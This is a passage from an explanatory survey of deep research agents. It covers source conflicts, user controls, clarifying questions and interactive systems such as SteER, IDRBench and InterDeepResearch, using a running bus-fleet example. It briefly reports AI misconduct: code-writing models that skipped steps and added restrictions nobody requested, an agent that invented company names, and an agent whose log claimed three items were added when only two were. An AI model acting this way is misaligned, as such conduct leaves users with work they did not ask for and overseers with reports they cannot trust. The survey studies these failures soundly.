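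In the Google and OpenAI runs, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the run. All the agents also tended to use what they found early and neglect what they found late, even when the later material was more relevant. They also favoured information that was repeated across passages. Zhan and colleagues grouped the retrieved passages by content and found that, among the most relevant quarter of the groups, the agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. An agent could therefore overlook a single page from a northern operator about winter range and use a dozen pages repeating a manufacturer's estimate instead.

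### When sources disagree

How a report should handle disagreement between sources depends on why they disagree. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) distinguishes answers that complement each other, conflicting opinions or research results, outdated information, and sources that are wrong. If two estimates of maintenance costs differ because only one includes a new battery, the report should give both and explain the difference. It should replace a battery price from 2018 with a recent one. If two good studies conflict about winter range, it should say which study found what.

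Some systems record conflicting evidence in their notes. MS-Agent's notes, for example, include a field for it, and the system can create a separate record of each conflict, with a description, a resolution and the notes involved. Even so, agents often miss conflicts in what they have read. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, that had all passed an automatic correctness check. It assessed in turn whether the main claim had a relevant citation, whether it had several, whether these were independent, and whether the answer dealt properly with any conflict.

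Of the answers, 33.2% cited several links that traced back to too few independent origins, as when news sites repeat one press release. At least another 12.5% ignored a conflict between their sources. The true share may be higher because the check stopped at each answer's first failure. Only 144 answers were checked for ignored conflicts, and 32 of those (22%) had one.

*DRNOISE* shows how much accuracy an agent can lose by missing a conflict between its sources. In one of its tasks, the agent has to find the supplier that held a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. It can work out the answer from the records by matching certificates with delivery dates. The researchers then added a short trade review that named the wrong supplier. Across the 100 tasks, adding one such document cut the accuracy of GPT-5.4 from 81.7% to 15.7% and that of Gemini 3.5 Flash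 from 96.3% to 26.0%. The agents had often retrieved the true records but still relied on the false document. Instructions to verify claims recovered some of the lost accuracy, but not all of it.

*DRNOISE* is a harsh test because the agent can copy the false answer from one page but has to combine several pages to find the true one. The official's question is similar, though, because a brochure gives the saving per bus in one line, while the evidence against it is spread across operators' logs, weather records and grid tariffs.

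Training can improve how a model handles such evidence. Zhao and colleagues used their checks as a reward to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write answers from a fixed set of documents. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 means passing every check, the model's average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19. The share of answers that passed every check doubled, but only from 4.9% to 9.8%.

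## What it means for a user to control the search

User control is the ability to change what a deep research agent does so that the result changes as the user intended. To test a control, one would compare several reports written with it to several written without it, because two runs on the same request can differ by chance.

A control can change how likely the agent is to make each move, or it can make some moves impossible. In the formula for a run, the probability of each move depends on the history so far, $H_t$. When the user writes a longer request, edits the research plan or sends a message halfway through, that text joins $H_t$ and changes the probabilities, but the agent can still make any move. When the user enters a strict list of permitted websites, the software stops the agent from opening pages on any other site, however useful they look.

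The difference between a setting and an instruction in the prompt matters to people who build on these agents. In *Restrict Deep Research to provided files*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer wanted the agent to search only a private set of files and asked whether a setting could switch off web search or whether a prompt instruction was the only way. According to the reply, a setting was planned for the agent's next version. Google added one in April 2026.

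### What users can change, and when

The official with the 40 diesel buses might want to change the question, for instance from whether to replace the whole fleet to which routes to electrify first. The official might instead want to change the strategy, or how the agent goes about answering, and have it find cold, hilly towns before it looks up what anyone paid. The official may also care about the sources, the time and money the run takes, and the form of the report, since the council may read two pages but not 25.

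Users can usually choose only among a few levels of effort. In June 2026, Perplexity moved its deep research into Computer, its general-purpose agent (The Daily Pac, 2026). Computer's four effort levels are Light, Standard, High and Ultra (Releasebot, *Perplexity Release Notes*, 2026). EmpirioLabs, which resells Perplexity's deep research model to developers, offers three levels and charges separately for each search and for the text that the model reads and writes. A developer who picks "high" therefore does not set the price, because the bill depends on how much the agent then does.

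Users learn about the subject as the run goes on, but changes also take more work the later they are made. Before the run, adding an item to the plan takes almost no work, but the official may not yet know that cold weather reduces range. Halfway through, the official might learn this from a page about a northern operator, if they happen to be watching. After the run, the official has a whole report to react to, but changing direction may take a second run.

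Users can start an exchange by editing a plan or interrupting, and the agent can start one by proposing a plan or asking a question. Benson (2025), in *The UX of Deep Research*, observed that OpenAI's agent usually asked questions at the start and never asked more later, even in runs of more than 60 steps. A question halfway through would hold up the run if the user had left, and Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* says users can leave the chat and wait for a notification.

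Sometimes the developer of a product decides whether its users see a plan before the research starts. According to Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, the agent proposes a plan first only if the developer turns on "collaborative planning". Otherwise it starts the research at once, so people who use a product built on the agent may never see a plan.

### Seeing, being known and feeling in charge

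Observability is how much the user can see of what the agent is doing and has done. Perplexity's Side Chat offers observability without control. While Computer works on a task, the user can ask about it in a separate chat, which uses a snapshot of the task and can't change it. A user can also have control without observability, since a strict site list limits the search even if the user never looks at the run.

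Personalisation means that the agent adapts its work to what it has stored or can look up about the user. If the official has connected a work email account, the agent may find a survey of the depot's grid connection there and use it. This improves the report, but the official controls only the agent's access to the account, not its decision to use the survey. If the agent used an outdated survey instead, the official might never notice.

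People can also feel in control without having any. An official who has spent ten minutes editing a plan may feel responsible for the report, even if the agent would have written the same one without the edits. Researchers can measure this feeling with a questionnaire, but they have to compare reports written with and without the edits to measure how much control the official had.

### Three failures of control

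Suppose the official sees on the progress display that the agent has taken its savings figure from a manufacturer's brochure. The official has observability and knows what should change, but the product provides no way to act on the run. A stop button would help a little, because the official could start again with a better request.

Now suppose the official writes "use evidence from towns with cold winters" and the agent adds this to its plan, but the final report still takes its savings figure from the large flat city. The official could change the plan, but the change had no effect on the result. This failure is harder to detect because the plan looks right, and the official would have to check the sources to discover it. Settings can fail in a similar way. If Claude isn't using the documents a user has connected, Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* advises asking for them in the prompt.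 When United Nations University ran an early test of Perplexity with web, academic and social sources all switched on, the agent reviewed 130 sources and cited only four Reddit links.

In the last case, the agent proposes to cover purchase price, running costs, charging equipment and the experience of other towns. The official can edit the plan, and the agent would follow the edits, but the official doesn't know enough to judge the plan. Unaware that a grid upgrade can take years, the official thinks the plan is complete and approves it, which gives the agent no new information. Google's sample code for approving a plan sends the message "Plan looks good!", and many users would probably write something similar. The approval may even do harm if the council takes it to mean that someone competent reviewed the method. The official might give a better reply if the plan also listed what the agent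 would leave out.

### The controls in late 2026

The table lists the controls described in the documentation for four products. The ChatGPT column follows OpenAI's help page as of November 2026. The Gemini column combines Google's help page from January with Google's product page, and the Claude column follows Anthropic's help page from June. The Perplexity column is the least certain because it relies on The Daily Pac, EmpirioLabs and Releasebot's copies of the company's release notes. A dash means these sources don't describe the control, although the product may still have it.

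| Control | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan editing | Before the run | Before the run | – | – |
| Site restriction | Only the chosen sites, or the chosen sites first | Users can switch off Google Search | – | Up to 20 sites to allow or exclude, for developers |
| Connected data | Files, and apps such as Google Drive and SharePoint | Files, Gmail, Drive and NotebookLM notebooks | Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Docs | Files and connected apps |
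| Live progress | Yes | Shows its reasoning | – | Side Chat about the running task |
| Interruption | To change the focus or the sources | – | – | Messages reach the agent at once or wait their turn |
| Activity history | Alongside the finished report | – | – | – |

Anthropic describes Claude as "determining exactly what to investigate next", and its page lists few ways for users to influence that choice beyond the prompt. A product can also add one control and remove another. In Mistral's Vibe, users can add, remove and reorder the steps of a plan, but they can't use their document libraries or connected apps while research mode is on.

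Most of the controls in ChatGPT's column were added on 10 February 2026. When Benson described the agent in April 2025, a user wrote a request, answered some questions and waited. According to OpenAI's release notes, the February update let users list sites to search, edit the research plan before the run and interrupt the agent during it. By default, the agent searches only the listed sites. With the option "Prioritize these sites", it gives them more weight but can search the rest of the web, so a manufacturer's brochure could still turn up. Users of deep research in ChatGPT Work can also steer it as it runs.

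Google's update of 21 April 2026 let developers revise the agent's research plan through a feature called collaborative planning. Users of the Gemini app had been able to revise plans from the start. Haas and Tadepalli also list live summaries of the agent's reasoning and the option to turn off web access entirely. Developers could also connect private databases through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside data and tools. To revise a plan, the developer's software sends a request written as an ordinary sentence. In Google's example, the plan is for a report on Google's own computer chips, and the request is for more on competitors' hardware and less on history. The software can revise the plan any number of times before approving it.

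### Universal Deep Research

Editing a plan changes what the agent covers. *Universal Deep Research* (Belcak and Molchanov, 2025), from NVIDIA, lets users write the whole procedure the agent follows. Belcak and Molchanov objected that existing agents followed a fixed strategy. Users couldn't enforce a ranking of preferred sources, have the agent automatically check information against reputable sources, or decide what each search should cost. They also couldn't combine one company's agent with another company's model.

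In this system, the user supplies a research prompt and a research strategy, usually a numbered list in plain English. A language model translates the strategy into a computer program, which then decides what happens at each step, a job that most agents leave to the model. The program calls a language model only for tasks that the strategy mentions, such as proposing search phrases or summarising text. It stores its findings outside the model's context window and gives the model small pieces as needed. A window of 8,000 tokens was enough for every run that Belcak and Molchanov tried.

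The simplest of their three sample strategies, without its many progress messages, goes like this:

1. Ask a language model for three search phrases that suit the prompt.
2. Search for each phrase and collect the results.
3. Ask a language model to write a detailed report from those results alone.

The "expansive" strategy divides the prompt into two topics and writes up to two search phrases for each. The "intensive" strategy searches for two phrases, uses the results to write two new phrases, and searches again.

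Belcak and Molchanov tried several ways to get the program to follow the strategy. When they let a model write the code freely, it often skipped steps, took shortcuts and added restrictions that the user hadn't asked for. This happened with every model they tried. Putting the strategy in a reasoning model's prompt was also unreliable, and so was translating each step separately. Finally, they had the model translate the whole strategy in one pass, with a comment above each piece of code stating which step it carries out. They report that this nearly eliminated the problem, but they give no failure rates. A user who can read code can also check the program against the strategy.

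Even a program that follows every step can produce a bad report. Belcak and Molchanov include sample reports that Llama 3.3 70B wrote with the simplest strategy. For a prompt about the most significant events of 1 May 2025, the searches returned lists of the month's holidays, and the report covers Labour Day and two Indian state holidays. The strategy had no step for checking whether the results answered the question. Another report, on the US stock market, gives the S&P 500's closing value as 5,375.86 but later describes the index as rising above 5,481.05. Belcak and Molchanov blame the model for misreading good search results. The user could add a step to catch such errors, but would first need to know that they occur.

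It's also hard to write a strategy without gaps. The intensive sample sets up two stores of text, one for the current round of searches and one for everything found so far. But no step puts anything into the second store, and the final step tells the model to write from "CONTEXT", which the strategy never defines. A model translating this strategy would have to fill these gaps, and if it filled them wrongly, the report could leave out what the first round of searches found.

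Belcak and Molchanov found that devising a strategy good enough for all of a user's questions was "a rather tedious process", even for users who appreciated the control. They don't say how many users they observed or how, so this is closer to an impression than a measurement. Their remedy is a library of ready-made strategies that users can adapt. Once a run has started, users can follow its progress, stop it, and request a report on what it has found so far, but they can't redirect it.

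### How much control is worth having

The official knows about the winters, the hills and the depot, which the agent may not be able to learn about on the web. The official also has to defend the recommendation to the council, which is difficult without any say in how the agent reached it. Control could be especially valuable early in a run, since Zhan and colleagues found that errors that cause further errors often occur then. Some professions have their own procedures for research. Belcak and Molchanov expect written strategies to be most useful in fields such as law, finance and health care, where companies now pay for custom-built systems.

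But controlling the search takes effort, which reduces the benefit of using an agent. An official who spends an hour writing a strategy and half an hour watching the run loses much of the time the agent saves. The effort may be worthwhile for a 40-bus purchase or a strategy that the town will use every year, but hardly for a first impression of the subject.

Users may also plan a search less well than the agent does. In the bus example, the agent added winter range to its plan because of something it read. The simplest strategy in Universal Deep Research would have run its three searches and written the report. A user can write a strategy that follows up on unexpected findings, but has to decide in advance how.

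To test how OpenAI's agent adapts, Benson asked it for a report on a meaningless string of letters and digits. The agent searched several kinds of websites, read about ways of encoding text, and wrote small programs that apparently tried to decode the string. After 12 minutes it delivered a report arguing in detail that the string meant nothing. Few users would have planned these steps. Benson also argues that such an agent can safely work alone because it only reads. If one page fails to load, it can use others, and nothing outside the run changes. This is true of the search, but the report could still lead the town to buy the wrong buses.

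Users can also steer the agent towards what they already believe. An official who favours electric buses could delete charging costs from the plan, restrict the search to the websites of clean-transport groups, and interrupt whenever a critical study appears. This is successful control by the definition above, because the result changes as the user intended, but the council would receive a one-sided report that looks like independent research.

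Agents tend to favour what they find early and what many pages repeat, so removing the user's controls wouldn't make the report neutral. The official can use a site list to exclude critics, but also to exclude sales brochures. Showing the council what the official changed would probably help more than removing the controls. ChatGPT's activity history might show these changes, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the history stays with a report downloaded as a Word file or PDF.

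The argument for letting the agent work on its own is much weaker against some controls than others. Telling it about the cold winters, steep routes and weak grid connection takes one sentence and no skill in searching. Dictating the search phrases takes longer and keeps the agent from adapting. A middle option is to ask one question at a time. The official could ask about winter range, read the answer, and then decide what to ask about the depot. The official would have to skip the meeting to do this, but would have a say at every turn without having to write a strategy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* warns that longer reports carry a higher risk of error, and suggests that targeted searches with a capable reasoning model are often more reliable in everyday use.

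## When the agent should ask the user a question

The official could tell the agent about the steep routes and the weak grid connection in less than a minute, if the agent asked. A clarification is a question the agent asks the user about what they want. It takes the user's attention and can delay the run, so at each point the agent has to choose between asking and proceeding on its best guess.

### The decision to ask or proceed

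Let $p$ be the chance that the agent has misread the user, $L$ the loss if it completes the run on that misreading, and $c$ the cost of interrupting. The agent should ask when

$$p \times L > c$$

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent has misunderstood what the official wants, a misdirected run wastes 20 minutes, and the official needs 2 minutes to answer a question. Proceeding without asking wastes 6 minutes on average, which is more than the 2 minutes needed to answer, so the agent should ask. With these times, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misunderstanding is above 10%.

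A question saves less time later in the run, because the agent can't recover the time it has already spent. Halfway through, asking saves at most 10 minutes. The average saving is 3 minutes, which is still more than the 2 minutes that asking takes. Four-fifths of the way through, the average saving is 1.2 minutes, and the agent should finish without asking. But $p$, the chance that the agent has been researching the wrong case, can also change during the run. If the agent reads at that point that hilly routes need a different kind of bus, $p$ might rise to 60%. The average saving would then be 2.4 minutes, enough to justify asking.

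In practice, the harm from a misreading and the delay from a question are both harder to estimate. If the official never notices the misreading, the town may buy the wrong buses, which is far worse than losing 20 minutes. If the official is away for an hour, a 2-minute question can delay the report by an hour. And if the question has only a 50% chance of uncovering the misreading, the average saving from asking at the start falls from 6 minutes to 3.

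The agent doesn't need to ask a question if it can find the answer elsewhere. Once it knows the town's name, for example, it can look up what the winters are like. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) describes G-STEER, which learns when to look for an answer in the user's profile or stored memory, when to ask, and when to stop. An agent can also let the user decide when to step in, as *InterDeepResearch* (2026) does by letting users pause and redirect a run.

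### How quickly an answer loses its value

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer still helps when it comes late. They gave agents tasks with one piece of information missing, then supplied it 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the expected length of the run. The agents couldn't ask for it, so the results don't depend on how well they ask questions.

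On a set of short tasks with software tools, information about the goal quickly became less useful the later the agents received it. When they received it 10% of the way through a task, they had a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The chance was 50% when they received it at 30%, and 39% at 70%, about the same as when they never received it (40%). Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, helped less when it came early, but its usefulness declined more slowly.

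The steep drop for goals rests on only 18 combinations of task and model, and it did not appear in the other two sets of tasks. In software repair, agents that learned the goal at the 90% point succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. In simulated office work, timing made no clear difference, perhaps because the agents failed most of the tasks anyway. None of the tasks involved writing a research report, where a misdirected search may still turn up useful material. Even so, settling the goal first seems sensible. The official's agent should find out whether the council is choosing between all 40 buses and none, or deciding which routes to electrify first, before it asks whose fuel prices to use.

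### SteER

Ai, Bursztyn and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research*, turned the decision into a formula that an agent can apply during a run. Their system, SteER, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML, explores a question as a tree. At each point $n$, it proposes several directions for further research and selects a varied subset. If it pauses, the user chooses among these directions and can add new ones. Otherwise, it pursues them all. SteER pauses when the expected gain, $\Delta EV$, exceeds the cost of interrupting, $C$:

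$$\Delta EV(n) > C(n), \qquad C(n) = C_0\left(1 + \frac{\text{pauses}_j}{\text{Tol}_j}\right)$$

The base cost $C_0$ is set between 0 and 1, and a higher value leads to fewer questions. Here $j$ is the main branch of the tree that SteER is working on, $\text{pauses}_j$ is the number of times it has already paused there, and $\text{Tol}_j$ is the assumed number of questions the user will tolerate there. Each pause therefore raises the cost of the next one on the same branch.

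To calculate the gain, SteER predicts which directions the user would keep. It calls this set $S$ and adds up what it would save by dropping the others:

$$\Delta EV(n) = \sum_{k \notin S} \left( C^{\text{exec}}_k - U_k \right)$$

Here $C^{\text{exec}}_k$ is the cost of exploring direction $k$ and everything below it in the tree. The direction's usefulness, $U_k$, depends mainly on how much exploring it would add about the user's interests, with smaller bonuses for neglected topics and new information.

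Suppose SteER has three possible directions on electric buses. It rates charging at 1.0, manufacturers' market shares at 0.4 and the history of electric buses at 0.3, and predicts that the official would keep only charging. In a tree with three levels and three branches at each point, exploring a first-level direction has a cost of 0.93, so dropping the other two gives a gain of (0.93 − 0.4) + (0.93 − 0.3) = 1.16. With $C_0$ at 0.7, as in the main comparison, SteER pauses. At the bottom level, the cost is only 0.5, so the same ratings give a gain of 0.3 and SteER proceeds. Like the simple rule, the formula makes late questions less likely.

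However, the formula doesn't count the value of anything the user might add. The weak grid connection may be the most valuable thing the official could mention, but it contributes nothing to $\Delta EV$. SteER can also proceed without a question when it is least sure which direction is best, whereas in the simple rule, uncertainty about the user is the reason to ask. SteER drops a direction from $S$ only if its best plausible rating is below the worst plausible rating of the leading one, and low confidence widens these ranges. If SteER had a confidence of 0.3 in each direction above, the ranges would overlap and all three would stay in $S$. The gain would then be zero, so SteER wouldn't ask.

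SteER also models the user with a short description and a list of topics the user wants covered. This user model starts with a single sentence about the user. After each pause, a language model adds what it can infer from the user's answer, and the updated user model guides the planning, the ratings and the final report. SteER has no method for reconciling contradictory answers.

Ai and colleagues tested SteER on 200 questions, each paired with one or more invented users. A language model played each user, who had a list of five to eight aspects that the report should cover. The main measure, alignment, is the share of these aspects that a report covers, with half credit for partial coverage. They compared SteER with OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research and with two open agents, GPT-Researcher and Open Deep Research, which ran on GPT-4o, as SteER did.

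| System | What it knew about the user at the start | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| SteER | One sentence | 85.70 |
| GPT-Researcher | Full description | 79.48 |
| Open Deep Research | Full description | 77.20 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | Full description | 75.72 |
| GPT-Researcher | One sentence | 74.59 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | One sentence | 72.73 |
| Open Deep Research | One sentence | 69.79 |

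The paper's headline gain of "up to 22.80%" is relative to the last row, a difference of 15.9 points. Against the strongest baseline, the gain is 7.83%, or 6.2 points. SteER paused fewer than three times per run on average, while a language model that judged for itself whether to pause did so far more often. The LLM judge still rated the reports by OpenAI's agent higher for depth and insight.

The simulated user chose directions by consulting the same list of aspects that the judge used for scoring, so every answer gave the agent part of the marking scheme. Real users also know what they want, and the agent asks questions to learn it, but few users could list five to eight requirements on demand. The judge is also a weak substitute for human readers, since its scores for individual aspects correlated with theirs at only 0.34.

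Twelve graduate students also made 58 comparisons of finished reports. They preferred SteER's reports in 86–90% of comparisons for covering the invented user's interests and in about 83% for staying on topic. This is good evidence that the reports suited the users they were written for. But the students never used SteER themselves, so their preferences don't show whether people would put up with the interruptions.

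### IDRBench

*IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking questions helps more generally, beyond a single system like SteER with its own rule for pausing. It ran seven models in the same research workflow, with and without the chance to ask. The 100 tasks came from DeepResearch Bench, half in English and half in Chinese, and each had an existing report. Many of the original requests were so detailed that they left little to ask about, so a language model shortened them by 10% to 90%.

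The agent could ask one or two questions at a time, once during planning, up to three times during the research and once before writing. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play the user. They gave it the existing report and told it to guide the agent toward a report "as similar as possible to the expected report" without revealing that it had that report. They then scored how closely each new report matched the existing one, from 0 to 100, by averaging five measures of similarity in wording and coverage.

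All seven models scored higher when they could ask the user questions, by an average of 6.39 points. GPT-5.1 gained the least, rising from 75.59 to 78.97, and Llama 4 Maverick the most, from 54.81 to 65.78. More questions didn't always mean a larger gain. Grok 4.1 Fast gained 7.97 points while pausing to ask about once per run, and Qwen3-235B gained 5.71 while pausing about three times. Asking also raised the cost of a report by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from $0.99 to $2.22, not counting the user's time.

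Across the 700 pairs of runs, reports improved in 74.4% of cases and got worse in 19.9%. The rest changed by no more than half a point. The team didn't measure how much repeated runs vary, so some of the improvements and declines may be due to chance. A report can also get worse because the agent asks a poor question or misuses the answer. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal et al., 2026) found that even targeted guidance didn't reliably improve reports over several rounds.

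Feng and colleagues also tested the timing of questions on 30 of the tasks:

| When the agent could ask | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.71 | 53.49 |
| Planning only | 75.78 | 62.31 |
| Research only | 75.27 | 57.69 |
| Before writing only | 74.26 | 55.18 |
| All three stages | 78.39 | 63.23 |

Asking questions during planning helped both models more than asking at any other single stage, even though planning allowed only one round of questions and the research stage allowed three. That one round produced nine-tenths of the gain from asking at all three stages for Llama, but less than half for Gemini, which also benefited considerably from later questions. An agent that can ask only once should probably do so before it starts searching.

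### Closeness to a target is not accuracy

A report can move closer to its target in IDRBench without becoming more accurate. If the target report on electric buses left out winter range, an agent could raise its score by leaving it out too. Feng and colleagues state that the benchmark doesn't directly assess factual accuracy or the quality of sources. Its scores measure whether an agent can find out which report somebody has in mind. That is useful, but the official also needs correct figures.

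*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy instead, using 210 questions with short answers. Each question describes something obscure using only features that it shares with something better known. One describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a fast projectile while the other side tries to intercept it. The answer is hornussen, a Swiss game played with a plastic puck, but the description also fits baseball. An agent can search the web or ask a simulated user, who answers only "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

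GPT-5 did best of the 17 models but got only 13.73% of the tasks right. When the researchers supplied the missing details, it got 67.88% right, so it failed mainly because it didn't obtain them. In a test on 50 of the tasks, GPT-5 asked roughly two questions per task when it could choose, and got 20% right. When it had to ask at least eight before answering, it got 40% right. GPT-4o-mini asked far more questions but stayed at 6% or below, presumably because it asked the wrong ones. OpenAI's deep research agent scored 6.67% on the full set.

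Asking questions can therefore improve an answer's accuracy as well as its fit with what the user wants, at least when the request is ambiguous. But Deng and colleagues wrote these requests so that searching alone couldn't resolve the ambiguity, and most real requests are less likely to mislead an agent. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

### What agents ask when the choice is theirs

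Newer models also varied widely in how often they asked. Gulati and colleagues gave three of them office tasks that lacked information, along with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through on average and Claude halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal. Claude completed 11% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 only 3%, so asking often clearly wasn't enough to complete them. The two models differ in many other ways, though, so this doesn't prove that Claude asked better questions.

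Commercial deep research agents usually ask questions before the run, if at all. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well these questions matched hidden preferences, which were either removed from the request or derived from the grading criteria. On two measures, OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents scored between 6% and 12%, while its own small model, trained to ask questions, scored 27% and 36%.

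Better questions led to better reports. OpenAI's agent scored 36.62 overall on DeepResearch Bench without questions, 40.26 with its own questions and 44.86 with the trained model's. Scores kept rising up to nine rounds of questions and fell at twelve. The user in these tests was simulated, so the time spent answering didn't matter. At 2 minutes per answer, the official would spend 18 minutes on nine rounds, almost as long as the misdirected run the questions are supposed to prevent.

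### Simulated users and real ones

A simulated user answers every question, never gets tired and doesn't change its mind. IDRBench also instructed its simulated user to redirect the agent whenever a question concerned something minor, so the agent could get good guidance from a bad question. A busy official would be more likely to answer the question as asked.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave complete information at the start and showed little real uncertainty, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models didn't reliably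 simulate users more realistically.

Researchers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. The simulated users were also poorer stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for other participants. Both studies used customer service tasks, where the user wants something definite, such as a refund. The gap between simulated and real users could well be larger in research, where users may not yet know exactly what they want.

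IDRBench compares simulated answers with those of two people, who answered Gemini 2.5 Pro's questions on ten tasks. The average score was 71.25 without questions, 76.76 with the people's answers and 78.42 with simulated answers. The people's answers therefore produced about three-quarters of the gain from simulated ones. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and the requests came from the benchmark, not from users who needed the reports.

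*Interaction as Intelligence* reports a larger benefit from a user study on difficult research tasks. Its interactive system improved task performance by 31.8 to 50.0 percentage points over a baseline and raised ratings for ease of collaboration by up to 27.7%. But the system also changed how the agent stored and ranked information from the conversation, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of asking questions. Researchers would have to watch people use such an agent on their own problems to find out whether well-timed questions are worth the interruption. Ai and colleagues list this as future work, including measuring mental effort and how much in control users feel.

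Such a study would also have to account for people who can't answer yet. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models users who begin with only a general direction and decide what they want specifically once they see relevant options. If the agent asks at the start, "What should the report focus on?", the official may say "cost" because nothing else comes to mind. If it asks later, "Some northern operators lost range in winter; does that matter for your routes?", the official can answer at once. The later question is easier to answer well, but the agent has less of the run left to use the answer.

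Offering options also gives the agent influence over what the user asks for. *DiscoverLLM* acknowledges that people with no initial direction may form their wishes entirely through the conversation. An agent that has read mostly manufacturers' brochures might ask the official to choose between battery sizes and financing plans, and the official might choose one without considering whether the depot can charge 40 buses.

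## Redirecting a run and revising the finished report

The official with the 40 buses may also notice a problem that the agent never asks about. If the official notices it while the agent is still working, they can interrupt with a correction, but this works only if the agent acts on it. If the report is finished, the official can ask for a revision, but agents often fail to make the requested change without damaging the rest of the report.

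### Three obstacles to stepping in

Before building *InterDeepResearch*, a system presented in March 2026, its developers at Zhejiang University interviewed eight frequent users of deep research products. Each picked a question they wanted to help research, gave it to their preferred product, and said aloud when and how they would have stepped in.

Participants mainly complained that they couldn't tell what the agent was doing. One user of OpenAI's agent could see that it was searching or reading, but not what it was looking for or what the page contained. Participants also had no good way to redirect a run. One sometimes noticed the agent going in the wrong direction and could "only watch helplessly". Once the report arrived, they had to open the cited pages and find the right passage to trace a conclusion to its evidence.

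The second obstacle is smaller now that ChatGPT users can interrupt a deep research run. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* describes an early step in November 2025, when users could first add information to a running query.

### A map of the run

*InterDeepResearch* records a run at three levels. The lowest is information, which includes the user's messages, search results, web pages and the agent's notes. Above that are actions, the steps that produce information, such as running a search or writing a note. The highest is sessions, which group consecutive actions. Each session ends at a milestone, such as a message from the user or a progress summary the agent must regularly write. A user can skim the milestones to see how far the run has got, then open a single action to read the page or note it produced.

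The system also draws the actions as a graph. Dashed lines connect them in the order they happened, and solid lines connect each action to the earlier ones whose information it used. In the bus run, solid lines might connect the agent's note on savings to the manufacturer's brochure and the study from the large flat city, but not to the page on cold weather. The official could then see that the agent had read about winter range but hadn't used it in the note.

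To check a statement, the user selects it and clicks "Trace". A second agent reads the information the statement was based on, finds a supporting passage, then looks for that passage's support, and continues until it reaches an original source. This saves the user a lot of clicking, although some users found it slow. The result also depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as support.

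The developers demonstrate all this with a headhunter looking for the Chinese founders in the Winter 2026 group of Y Combinator, a company that funds startups. She traces one name to a website called "Company Launch Tracker" and realises that the agent is collecting names haphazardly, so she stops it and tells it to find a complete list of companies first. It finds one, but many of the company pages it then tries to open don't exist. She compares the names with the list, discovers that the agent has invented them, and stops it again, telling it to follow the list strictly.

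Her first correction relies on professional experience, which led her to suspect that a complete list existed. The second requires only careful comparison. She has to be watching the run to make either correction, and the official in a meeting isn't watching it.

### What 15 users thought of it

After a guided tour, fifteen frequent users of deep research products tried the system on one task from a prepared set and one of their own, then rated it from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.80 for showing what the agent was doing, 4.60 for the graph, 4.40 for steering and 4.27 for navigating the material. Some participants wanted more control, such as being able to delete or edit information the agent had already collected.

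The study had no comparison group, so the ratings can't show how much better the system is than an ordinary product. The developers didn't measure whether users' corrections improved the results, and participants' 4.47 rating of the results is also an opinion. One participant was "quite confident" that the report was truthful because trust had built up during the work, but that confidence may not have been justified. The system did well on two search benchmarks, but no user intervened in those runs.

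### ResearStudio's editable plan

*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) lets users change almost everything the agent works with. One model writes the research plan to an ordinary text file, and another carries it out. The user can watch every command and file change, and can pause the run at any time, which halts all calls to the language models. The user can then edit the plan, the agent's code or its data, and resume. If the plan left out the depot's grid connection, the official could add it to the file. The user can also compare versions of a file and restore an earlier one.

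On GAIA, the set of multi-step questions for assistants, ResearStudio scored about 70% (the paper gives both 69.70% and 70.91%), compared with 67.36% for OpenAI's deep research agent. Nobody paused ResearStudio or edited anything during this test, so the score shows that an agent built for intervention can still work well alone. It doesn't show whether the agent follows an edited plan or whether editing improves the answer.

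Yang and Weng acknowledge that they haven't measured the benefit of human intervention. They add that it depends on users who know enough to spot subtle errors and have the patience to keep watching.

### Seeing more without catching more

A clearer view of a run doesn't necessarily help people find its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, participants saw the agent's normal display, a long list of steps with summaries. They worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a food order, when the agent had added only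 two.

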